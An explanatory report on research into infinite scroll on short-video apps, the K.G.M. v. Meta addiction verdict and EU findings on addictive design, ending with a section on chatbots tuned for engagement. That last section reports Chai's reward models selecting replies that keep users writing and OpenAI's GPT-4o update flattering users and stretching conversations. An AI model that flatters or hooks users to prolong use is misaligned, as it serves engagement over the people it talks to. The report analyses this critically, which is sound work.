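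## Interrupting infinite scroll on short-video apps

The feeds on TikTok and Instagram Reels never end, and each swipe starts another clip. This design, known as infinite scroll, lacks the stopping cue that the end of a page or a TV season provides. Researchers have tried to add such cues with pop-ups, vibrations, buttons and delays. People often stop scrolling soon after an interruption, but the experiments provide much less evidence about whether they would have stopped anyway or had wanted to continue.

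### Why short clips can be hard to stop watching

Clips are also much shorter than episodes. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) logged 20 people's TikTok use for their study *Am I in Control?* and found that they swiped about every 15 seconds. At that pace, someone would get through about 100 clips in 26 minutes, the average length of a viewing in the Netflix autoplay experiment. TikTok's ranking can learn from each clip, because users either watch it to the end or swipe it away. Netflix learns little when a viewer plays two more episodes of a series they had already chosen.

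A hundred clips also mean a hundred chances to stop. Users normally have to swipe to get the next clip, so they can't drift on by doing nothing, as they can with autoplay. *Just One More Clip* offers a model of why these chances may not help. A minute of watching is worth x compared with doing something else. Temptation adds κ to each minute, but only for the next χ minutes. When people decide whether to watch a clip that lasts n minutes, they therefore act as if it were worth

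$$n x + \min(n, \chi)\,\kappa$$

Suppose watching is really worth −1 per minute, and temptation adds 3 per minute but reaches only two minutes ahead.

| Length of clip | Value at the moment of choice | Actual value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | −1 |
| 5 minutes | 1 | −5 |
| 10 minutes | −4 | −10 |

This person would turn down a ten-minute video but watch one-minute clips all evening. Before each clip they intend to stop two minutes later, because nothing beyond that point tempts them yet. A minute later the next two minutes tempt them just as much, so they put off stopping again.

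The model assumes that nobody anticipates this, whereas participants in the 2020 experiment with payments and limits underestimated their temptation by only about a quarter. The evidence that length matters is also weak. It comes from 353 series on an American app for dramas with episodes of about a minute. Completion rates averaged 11.4 percent and were about 2.4 percentage points lower for each additional minute of episode length. But series with longer episodes take longer to finish, so we would expect fewer people to finish them even without temptation.

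*Short-form video platforms drive mobile overuse*, a study of 1,764 American phone users, compares people who took up TikTok with people who took up Instagram or Facebook before those apps had short videos. Short video increased total phone time by up to 17 percent. It had no consistent effect on how many times a day people used their phones, so they probably stayed on longer each time, which would fit with short videos making it harder to stop. But people chose which app to join, and TikTok ranked content differently from its competitors, so we can't tell from the study how much the short format contributed.

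### Interruptions after 15 minutes

*Can't Stop* (Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues, September 2026) reports the most detailed field test of interruptions for short video. For seven days, an app on the phones of 104 Android users in the United States and Britain tracked their scrolling on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube Shorts. Whenever someone had scrolled for 15 minutes without a break, the app randomly chose one of three interruptions.

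The first was a pop-up that suggested taking a break, which people could dismiss with a tap. The other two grew stronger over three and a half minutes. In one, black spots gradually covered the screen, 3,000 of them by the end. In the other, the phone vibrated every few seconds, then harder and more often until it vibrated constantly.

| Interruption | Median time until people stopped | Average rating (0 to 1) | Median time until the next long session |
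|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up | 7 seconds | 0.48 | 4.3 hours |
| Vibration | 28 seconds | 0.42 | 3.2 hours |
| Black spots | 56 seconds | 0.39 | 3.3 hours |

The pop-up worked fastest, although many designers favor subtler obstacles. But every session that reached 15 minutes was interrupted, so there was no control group to show when people would have stopped on their own.

The black spots provide a rough substitute. Half of these sessions had ended after 56 seconds, when the screen was still mostly clear because 90 percent of the spots appeared in the last 30 seconds. Many of these people were probably about to stop anyway. If so, the pop-up shortened the typical session, which had already lasted more than 15 minutes, by about 49 seconds, or 5 percent.

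The payments could have distorted even this comparison. Participants earned about 60 cents for each questionnaire, which appeared only when they stopped scrolling after an interruption. The pop-up made it obvious that a questionnaire was waiting, and the first few spots may have done the same for people who noticed them. People also counted as having stopped if they left the feed to read their messages.

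The medians don't reflect how long some people kept scrolling. Meinhardt and colleagues took the pop-up from an earlier study, in which people needed three and a half minutes on average to stop. Such a high average suggests that some people ignored the pop-up for a long time, and they may be the ones who most need help.

The researchers looked for such people by measuring self-control and impulsivity in a survey. Participants with low self-control stopped sooner with the pop-up than with the vibrations, while the type of interruption made little difference for those with high self-control. The researchers conclude that apps might tailor interruptions to their users. However, the pop-up's advantage was also largest among the least impulsive participants. Impulsive people tend to have low self-control, so the two results suggest opposite ways to tailor interruptions, and it seems too early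 to try.

After stopping, participants rated whether the interruption was useful, fitted their goals and left them in control, among other things. People who took more than about a minute to stop after the pop-up gave it lower ratings. The study did not measure regret, which these ratings may not reflect, since someone can find an interruption annoying and still be glad it ended the session.

Meinhardt and colleagues modeled their pop-up on the reminders that TikTok and Instagram already use. Their results suggest why such a reminder could look effective without saving people much time. If most people who see it are about to stop anyway, users would often leave soon after it appears, even if it barely affected their daily use. To measure its effect, TikTok would have to withhold the reminder from a random group of users and compare how long both groups spend on the app each day.

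### A button in the feed

Monge Roffarello and De Luca changed the feed itself instead of waiting 15 minutes to interrupt it. Their browser extension could pause TikTok's feed after a fixed number of videos until the user pressed a "load more" button. It could also stop videos from playing until the user clicked on them. All 20 participants tried the normal feed, each change separately, and both changes together.

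Having to click on every video raised participants' average score for their sense of control from 4.56 to 5.25. The "load more" button raised it only to 4.75, an increase that could be due to chance. Yet participants liked the button best, and many found clicking on every video tiresome. One explained, "When I enter the platform, I do so to let myself be carried along."

The participants overestimated how long they had been scrolling, by an average of four and a half minutes in sessions that lasted between 4 and 12 minutes. The overestimate shrank to a little over three minutes when they had to click on each video, though individual guesses varied enormously. Seeing so many unrelated clips may make a session feel long. If people also overestimate the time at home, they keep scrolling for some reason other than thinking that only a few minutes have passed.

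The researchers ended every session themselves, so the experiment can't show whether the button would make anyone stop sooner. It does suggest that people could accept a feed with breaks. Someone who wants to watch 20 videos without interruption can still press a button after the twentieth.

### The same endless feed without personalization

An interruption stops a feed that is both endless and personalized, so studying interruptions can't tell us which of the two keeps people there. An experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, was designed to separate them. *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes the plan for a version that began in December 2024. For four weeks, one group would use Douyin as usual, another would use it only as logged-out guests, and a third would not use it at all. People in the last two groups would earn an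 extra 10 yuan, or about $1.40, for each week they followed the rules. A computer program would check their accounts eight times a day.

Guests on Douyin still get an endless supply of short clips, so if they use the app less than people with the usual feed, the format can't explain the difference.

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* summarizes the results of an experiment with the same three groups. People who had gone without personalization used Douyin less after the four weeks ended. They also felt more efficient at work or in their studies and viewed Douyin more negatively. People who had stayed off Douyin showed no significant change in their later use, and their mental health was worse. The summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so they may be small.

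Surprisingly, a complete break reduced later use less than a duller feed did. If a weaker habit were the explanation, we would expect the people who stayed away completely to cut down at least as much. Perhaps the guests kept opening Douyin out of habit and learned that it was no longer worth it, while the others remembered the feed they had enjoyed. Douyin's recommendations may also have got worse because the company had no recent data on what the guests liked, a possibility Gao and colleagues planned to ask about. But the company would have had no recent data on the people who stayed away either.

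Logging out changes the ranking, but it also removes easy access to the accounts people follow and the friends they message, which could explain part of the reduction in use. The results also don't show whether personalization creates temptation or simply finds better clips. The guests' greater efficiency hints that they didn't need all the time they had spent on the app, but they rated their efficiency themselves.

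### Why a short delay might be enough

People can dismiss a pop-up at once, while they are still tempted. Allcott and colleagues suggest that even a short wait could make a difference if temptation fades quickly, because people would be deciding whether to scroll later, which doesn't tempt them yet.

The person in the earlier example is tempted only by the next two minutes. If they reach a time limit they set for themselves and can extend it immediately, the next minute seems worth 2, so they continue. If they have to wait two minutes first, every minute they could ask for seems worth its actual value of −1, so they leave. Someone who needs the app to find the address of a party would still accept the wait, but a strict block would stop them too.

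The 2020 experiment can test this idea because the researchers randomly set the wait for extending a limit to 0, 2, 5 or 20 minutes. Screenshots in the appendix by Allcott and colleagues show that, before the wait began, people chose how many extra minutes they wanted, so they were choosing for a later moment, as the theory requires.

Allcott and colleagues are working with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer on a paper comparing the delays, "Flexibility through Delay", which was still in preparation when Allcott and colleagues' brief came out in June 2026. If temptation fades within two minutes, a two-minute wait should prevent almost as much overuse as a 20-minute wait. A much larger reduction after 20 minutes would be harder to interpret. It could mean that temptation lasts longer than two minutes, but a long wait also discourages people who have a good reason to continue. It would help to know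 whether people with the longest delay responded by setting looser limits.

The best-known app based on a delay, one sec, makes people wait briefly when they try to open an app they have chosen to restrict, then lets them decide not to open it. Ahmed and colleagues cite a field experiment with 280 people in which one sec cut the number of times people actually opened such apps by 57 percent over six weeks. The experiment's main result counts openings, not minutes, so it doesn't show whether people stayed longer once they were in. The offer to turn back could also have worked without the wait, by making people notice what they were doing.

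There is some indirect evidence that the urge to scroll passes. In the study by Meinhardt and colleagues, only about 14 percent of the next long sessions started within five minutes of an interruption. But the app recorded only sessions that reached 15 minutes, so it would have missed someone who came back at once and scrolled for ten minutes.

*Just One More Clip* simulates forced breaks for viewers who are about to pay for more episodes. A one-minute break would make the average user about 5 cents better off, and a five-minute break about 18 cents. The model behind these figures already assumes that temptation is brief for many people, so they illustrate the theory but don't test it.

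A delay that works at first may lose its effect. Ahmed and colleagues mention a study in which smartwatch prompts initially reduced screen time but did less after two weeks. Lukoff and colleagues describe another tool whose users tended to start with demanding restrictions and gradually switch to easier ones. The one sec experiment is reassuring here because it lasted six weeks, while a seven-day study is too short to show whether people will get used to a pop-up.

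### Which sessions people regret

A good interruption would end the sessions people later regret and leave the others alone. Participants in the study by Ahmed and colleagues regretted sessions more at night and after using a productivity app. In interviews, people described turning to social media to put off an unwanted task. A clip that is fun on a free afternoon can, at other times, keep someone awake for an extra hour or delay an essay due the next day.

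What people do in the app also matters. Ahmed and colleagues review earlier research in which people rarely regretted sending messages or posting, but often regretted scrolling through a feed. Many regretted sessions had started with a purpose. In an analysis of more than 34,000 phone screenshots, people strayed from what they had set out to do in about 60 percent of sessions.

These findings make a fixed 15-minute timer look crude. It goes off too late for someone who opens Instagram to answer a friend and gets stuck in the feed two minutes later, and too early for someone who has decided to watch clips for half an hour on the train.

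Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict regret before a session began. They used phone data such as the time of day and the previous app, and scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score was 0.73, and adding heart rate and other smartwatch data raised it only to 0.74. The predictions were good enough to be useful for just 5 of 19 participants. Since the gap between intended and actual time was the best predictor of regret, an app might do better to ask people, when they open it, how long they want to stay.

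### Would people choose a feed that ends?

Almost all of these experiments make scrolling slower or more annoying, which also discourages use that people value. Few researchers have removed infinite scroll from people's everyday use, and none appear to have done so for a large random sample on a major short-video app. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a study in which people were 21 percent less distracted when a tool disabled infinite scroll and similar features, but it is unclear how much of that reduction came from disabling infinite scroll. Platforms could run a much better test by giving randomly chosen users a feed with pages and tracking them for months.

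They would also have to ask people in advance which version they want. Allcott and colleagues call for more research that separates addictive features from engaging ones. Gao and colleagues planned to ask their participants whether they were willing to turn off Douyin's personalized recommendations. That is a step in this direction, but the answers wouldn't show what people think of the endless format, because someone might want to keep TikTok's ranking and still choose a feed that ends after 20 clips.

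## K.G.M. v. Meta and the European cases on addictive design

Platforms constantly test new features on their users, but outside researchers rarely see the results. Courts and regulators can require companies to hand over internal documents, and courts can make executives testify. Legal cases are therefore a good source of evidence about what the companies knew when they chose features such as infinite scroll and autoplay.

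In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing or operating Instagram and YouTube. It awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman whom court papers call K.G.M. The European Commission, which enforces EU rules for large platforms, made similar accusations in preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 and Meta in July.

### Why the lawsuit was about design

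K.G.M. started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). She sued in 2023, alleging that addictive use of the platforms had contributed to depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, an obsessive worry about flaws in one's appearance. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, but both settled before the trial, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*.

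Section 230, an American law from 1996, generally protects internet companies from liability for what other people post. K.G.M.'s lawyers therefore had to argue that the platforms' design had harmed her, regardless of what she watched. Meta replied that infinite scroll had only led her to content, so her claim was really about the content.

In November 2025, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court rejected Meta's argument in her *Minute Order* (2025). She held that a company can be liable for a feature that drives someone to keep consuming harmful content, and that Meta could still try to convince the jury that the content was to blame. She found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether the features had harmed K.G.M., but did not decide that question herself.

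Part of that evidence was K.G.M.'s own testimony that infinite scroll on Instagram had harmed her and that autoplay on YouTube had contributed to her addiction. An expert witness concluded that some of YouTube's features could cause the kind of harm she described. This evidence differs from an experiment because K.G.M. could describe how she used an endless feed but couldn't know how long she would have spent on one that ended.

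At the trial, the companies argued that K.G.M. kept watching because of the content, not the "scroll mechanism", according to Product Law Perspective (2026). FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that they also questioned the science behind social media addiction and suggested that alleged abuse by her parents had caused her problems.

### What the jury decided

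The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. According to Good Morning America (2026), ten of the twelve sided with K.G.M. on every question, which is enough for a verdict in a California civil case.

The jurors found that both companies had been negligent, meaning they had failed to take reasonable care, and that the companies should have warned users of the danger. They also found that this negligence had been a "substantial factor" in harming K.G.M. A substantial factor need not be the only cause (Thomson Reuters, 2026), so jurors could accept that her family life had contributed to her problems and still find the companies liable.

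The jury held Meta responsible for 70 percent of the harm and YouTube for 30 percent. Those shares determined how the companies split the compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the harm. According to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, the jury set punitive damages for each company separately, but each amount matched that company's share of the compensatory damages.

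| Damages | Meta | Google (YouTube) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The questions in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) are about the "design or operation" of Instagram as a whole. They don't mention infinite scroll, notifications or any other feature, and the word "addiction" doesn't appear. The verdict therefore doesn't show which features, if any, the jurors thought were harmful.

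### What the companies knew and what they wanted

Jurors can find a company negligent for being careless, even if they don't decide that it knew about a danger. The question on warnings was whether Meta knew, or should "reasonably have known", that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors.

Punitive damages also required clear and convincing evidence of "malice, oppression, or fraud", which the jury found for each company in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*. Under California law, malice includes consciously disregarding other people's safety, so a company can act with malice without wanting to hurt anyone. When Kuhl upheld the award in June 2026, she cited Meta's "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors, according to *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026) by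 the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M.

A company that intends to increase usage may know that some users will lose control but not want them to, just as someone who speeds to get to work knows that speeding is dangerous but doesn't intend to hit a pedestrian. The punitive damages suggest that the jury believed something like this about Meta and Google. They don't show that either company set out to make people use its product against their own wishes.

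Kuhl came closer to describing such an aim for YouTube. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her as finding substantial evidence of features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". But in this kind of review, a judge decides whether the evidence could support the verdict, not whether she would have reached it herself. Her words also describe the features' effect, which Google may not have intended.

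We could learn more about the companies' reasons from internal documents. The Free Press Journal describes two that K.G.M.'s lawyers showed the jury. In one, someone at Meta wrote, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." The other showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram requires users to be at least 13.

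| Evidence | Feature | Measure of usage | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta document on "tweens" | none | none | Meta wanted to attract children |
| Meta document on 11-year-olds | none | return visits | Meta knew that children below its age limit kept coming back |
| Internal exchange quoted by Haidt and Rausch | none, but a company goal | number of sessions | a senior employee feared that the goal made the product more addictive |
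| K.G.M.'s testimony | infinite scroll, autoplay, likes, notifications | time spent, which she described as all day | the features affected her |

The documents shown to the jury are damaging to Meta, but they are more about users' ages than about self-control. Children may return to an app because they love it or because their friends are there, so returning doesn't by itself show a self-control problem. The internal exchange described earlier is more relevant because it links a usage target to addiction. Meta's unpublished deactivation study measured how people felt, not overuse.

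None of this evidence shows a company running an experiment, finding that a feature increased unwanted use, and keeping the feature anyway. Such an experiment may not exist, since a company that measures only usage never finds out which minutes people regret. But more documents may still come out. *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told* (Clough, 2026) reports that in November 2026, plaintiffs in the related federal cases accused Meta of improperly withholding tens of thousands of documents as legally privileged until a court ordered a review. The plaintiffs want the judge to penalize Meta.

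### Appeals and later trials

Kuhl denied the companies' requests for a new trial on June 9, 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube soon did the same (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" and that K.G.M.'s lawyers improperly got around Section 230 and the First Amendment.

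K.G.M.'s case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. The next two teenagers selected for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims. Jury selection began in late October for another trial, in which two plaintiffs blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive habits. Meta settled with the second plaintiff two days later (The Korea Times, *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*, 2026). Snap, the last remaining defendant, then settled too (Novak Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, had been expected to testify. The next test trials are due to start in March 2027.

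In the biggest settlement, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to nearly every US state and territory and to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. $5 billion of that depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The first school district selected for trial has also settled with all the companies. In September, TikTok agreed to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits for teenagers.

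These sums show that the companies took the risk of losing seriously, but not that the claims were true, because a company may also settle to avoid bad publicity, legal costs or an unpredictable jury. When a case settles, executives don't have to testify and no jury weighs the evidence, so K.G.M.'s is still the only one of the Los Angeles cases to reach a verdict.

### What one plaintiff's case can show about other users

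The jury decided that the companies had harmed K.G.M., who had used their products since early childhood. It didn't have to decide how many other people they had harmed or what the products do to a typical user.

The verdict is compatible with a very small average effect on users, and a large average effect wouldn't prove that K.G.M. should have won. Suppose a feature seriously harms one in every 1,000 users and doesn't affect the rest. Among 10 million users, 10,000 would be harmed, and each might have a good case. But an experiment with 2,000 randomly chosen users would include only about two of them, so its average result would hardly change. If a feature instead made everyone waste ten minutes a day, a large experiment could easily detect the effect, but no user would win millions of dollars for the lost time.

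The trial's evidence about the companies applies beyond K.G.M.'s case. If Meta knew that Instagram's design was dangerous to minors, it knew that millions of children were at risk. But other juries will hear about different plaintiffs and may interpret the same documents differently.

The jury also didn't have to decide whether K.G.M. used the platforms more than she would have chosen in advance. That standard is hard to apply to young children, because a nine-year-old might plan to spend all day on Instagram, and that wouldn't make all day the right amount. The evidence on warnings partly concerned what a parent would have chosen. K.G.M.'s mother testified that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known about the dangers earlier.

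### The dispute over the word "addiction"

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, distinguished clinical addiction from problematic use when he testified at the trial. The distinction helps Meta, but it is also reasonable. Someone who regularly spends 20 minutes longer on Instagram than they planned has a different problem from someone who can't stop while their health, schoolwork and friendships deteriorate.

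Users often call a milder problem an addiction. In *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly*, Anderson and Wood (2025) found that about 18 percent of the adult Instagram users they surveyed at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, but only about 2 percent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Many of the others may just have had a strong habit. We should therefore be careful when survey respondents call themselves addicted, as some of the college students on TikTok did.

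But unwanted use can be common even when clinical symptoms are rare. The 2020 experiment with payments and time limits found substantial overuse without assuming that any participant had a disorder. If 2 percent of adults are at risk of addiction, most overuse probably comes from people who aren't. We also can't infer much from that figure about children who start using Instagram at nine.

Lawyers sometimes also stretch the word "addiction" to cover the fear of missing out (FOMO). Reason's *Another social media 'addiction' trial starts today* (2026) criticizes a trial of Meta that began in August, partly over claims that the company had encouraged FOMO. The article warns that lawyers could use the same arguments against religious groups and fast food. A company may deserve criticism for exploiting FOMO, but as the study of college students showed, FOMO can keep people on a platform without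 any overuse, so calling them addicts confuses two different problems.

### Can design be separated from speech?

The most important legal objection to the verdict is that a platform's design is part of how it communicates. The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* points out that recommendation and ranking affect how long people stay on a platform, but also determine which information they see. If companies can be sued whenever a recommendation leads to harm, they may hide controversial but lawful posts.

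The institute, a think tank, accepts that some features can be judged separately. Its example is a lawsuit over Snapchat's speed filter, which overlaid a user's speed on a photo or video. The plaintiffs argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving, and a federal appeals court let their claim proceed because Snap's duty to design a safe product didn't depend on its role as a publisher. The institute wants plaintiffs to identify a specific design choice, a foreseeable risk, a reasonable precaution and a causal link to the injury. The verdict in K.G.M.'s case doesn't name a design choice, so we can't tell whether it would meet this standard.

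Infinite scroll and autoplay are fairly easy to separate from speech. A platform could add a page break after every 20 posts without changing which posts it shows or in what order. Personalized ranking is harder to separate, and the Douyin experiment suggests it may matter more. If personalization is the main reason people stay on these apps, courts that allow claims about scrolling but not about ranking could leave that cause unaddressed.

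California addressed ranking directly in SB 976, a 2024 law on "addictive feeds". It requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor a feed that recommends posts based on data about that user. The law defines a feed as addictive by how the platform selects posts, even if no one overuses it. It would generally allow an endless feed of posts from accounts the user follows. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law as a restriction on speech. In September 2025, at an early stage of the case, a federal appeals court let most of the law stand, reasoning that whether a personalized feed counts as speech depends on how its algorithm works. The litigation continued into 2026.

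Design is even harder to separate from content in chatbots. The R Street Institute argues that almost everything an AI system does reflects some decision about its design, from its training to its memory, so a plaintiff could describe nearly any answer as a design defect. But it concedes that a company that markets a chatbot as a companion may find it harder to deny responsibility when people come to rely on the chatbot.

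### The European findings

The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company can break these rules by failing to look into a risk, so the European Commission doesn't have to prove that the platform injured a particular person or how much harm resulted.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalized recommendations as the addictive features. The Commission says TikTok's risk assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also considers TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss, a weakness they share with the pop-up reminders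 discussed earlier.

The European Commission named the same four features in its July findings. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. In both cases, the Commission drew on the companies' risk assessments, internal data and documents, a review of scientific research, and interviews with experts.

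TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that TikTok is the most-used platform after midnight among 13-to-18-year-olds in the EU, and that 7 percent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on it. The first figure matters more, because people in the study by Ahmed and colleagues regretted night sessions more than others. Still, the Commission has not published an estimate of how much any of the four features adds to use, and independent research on infinite scroll is too limited to provide one. The findings are stronger evidence that the companies neglected warning signs than that a particular feature caused the problem.

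The Commission wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system. Meta would have to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make recommendations less "engagement-oriented".

If infinite scroll were off by default, adults who like it could turn it back on at a moment when they may not be tempted. The number who did so would help show whether people want an endless feed, although some people would leave it off out of inertia, just as most people now leave autoplay on.

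TikTok called the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. Meta has likewise rejected the allegations against it in Milan, where an Italian parents' association wants a court to order the removal of potentially manipulative algorithms. Meta points to safeguards such as its Teen Accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Italian court delays ruling in Meta, TikTok social media case*. The court has postponed its decision until January 21, 2027. Some legal scholars have also criticized the Commission. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable and the announcement partly symbolic.

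In November 2026, the Commission issued further preliminary findings against TikTok, this time about "rabbit holes" of similar videos on topics such as sadness and body image. It suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time to choose videos and rely more on what users explicitly say they want. Changing how the feed selects videos would be a much more fundamental change than adding breaks. A senior official admitted that the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model, according to AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026).

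Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok called the new findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Both companies can inspect the Commission's files and respond before it makes a final decision. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine each company up to 6 percent of that company's worldwide annual revenue.

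## Chatbots selected for longer conversations: Chai and ChatGPT

Lawsuits revealed how Meta chose its features and targets, whereas Chai Research published its method itself. Chai's app lets people chat with invented friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained a model on whether users kept writing, and how much longer conversations then became. OpenAI says it doesn't optimize ChatGPT for time spent, but it does track how often people come back.

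### How Chai chose its replies

Chai's chatbot ran on GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by today's standards. The company had trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made its replies bland. Irvine and colleagues then added a reward model, a second model that scored each reply by how engaging users were likely to find it.

A reward model learns from labeled examples. Paying people to label millions of replies would have been expensive, so the researchers took three kinds of labels from the app's records. Under the first, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least one or two more messages. Under the second, it counted as engaging unless the user pressed a button to get a different reply. The third used star ratings, which the app requested for 5 percent of replies.

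For a reply r, the reward model estimates

$$R(r) = P(y = 1 \mid r,\ \text{conversation so far})$$

where y is 1 if the reply counts as engaging. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted several replies, usually four. The user saw only the one with the highest score.

In a live test, adding a reward model trained on 12 million replies with the first label made the chatbot's conversations 51 percent longer. An increase this large can come from a small change in each reply. If people write back after 90 percent of replies, a conversation has 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 user messages on average. Raising the 90 percent to just over 93 percent brings the average to 15.

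The researchers also ran a 30-day experiment on new users, comparing three reward models with the plain chatbot:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

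These are relative changes, so if 10 percent of users had still been active on day 30 with the plain chatbot, the best reward model would have raised that to 13 percent.

The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with "X%" in place of some results. Its summary gives the largest gain in conversation length as 70 percent, but the highest figure in the results section is 54 percent. Still, Chai tested the method on thousands of real users, and the gains are far too large to be due to chance.

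### Worth more, or harder to leave?

The first label counts a reply as a success if the user sends any further message. People may write back because the reply moved them, because it ended on a cliffhanger, or to correct the chatbot's misunderstanding. If someone gets exactly the advice they needed and leaves to act on it, the reply counts as a failure.

Chai built this problem, which Kleinberg and colleagues described for feeds, into how it chose every reply. Its reward model learned whatever correlated with further messages, including things that have little to do with value to the user. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Romance may not have caused this, since people already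 attached to a chatbot probably write more anyway. But a reward model trained on such conversations would tend to favor romantic replies either way.

The 30-day experiment can partly separate how much users value a chatbot from how hard they find it to stop using it. People decide whether to come back the next day after the conversation has ended, so return visits should be a better measure of value than conversation length. The label that lengthened conversations the most increased return visits the least, which suggests that users got little out of some of the added messages. The difference between 12.1 and 24.7 percent in return visits is probably real, since each figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

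Return visits are far from perfect evidence, though, because people also come back out of habit or because they underestimate how long they will stay once they start. All three reward models increased both conversation length and return visits, so the experiment doesn't show the warning sign Kleinberg and colleagues suggested, in which fewer people open an app but those who do stay longer. Chai could have asked users how long they meant to chat, but it doesn't report doing so.

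The star ratings were the most direct measure of what users thought of a reply. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84 percent of the replies they rated, so the ratings contained little information. A reward model that predicted four-star replies barely changed conversation length, and the researchers didn't report its effect on return visits.

### The GPT-4o update

At OpenAI, usage most clearly influenced a chatbot's behavior at a later step, when the company chose between finished versions of a model. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on which of two replies users preferred, a comparison ChatGPT offered millions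 of times a day (quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*). Both signals record people's opinions of a reply, so they resemble Chai's star ratings more than its count of further messages.

OpenAI tested the candidate versions on small groups of users and compared what it calls "usage patterns" as well as users' ratings and preferences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, cite four employees who said that users preferred the replies of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to flatter people. OpenAI released it anyway, and says it did so because of the positive signals from users who had tried it.

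Many users complained about the flattery, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after its release. OpenAI said the new signals had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company didn't say that people had been using ChatGPT too much, and the episode doesn't show that they had, since the test users may simply have enjoyed the praise. But the staff's complaint was partly about prolonged conversations, and a higher rate of return visits had counted in the version's favor. Neither account includes the size of that increase or how much it affected the decision.

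### Return visits instead of time spent

A few months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that it pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. In its advertising principles, published shortly before it began testing ads in 2026, OpenAI stated more bluntly that it does "not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

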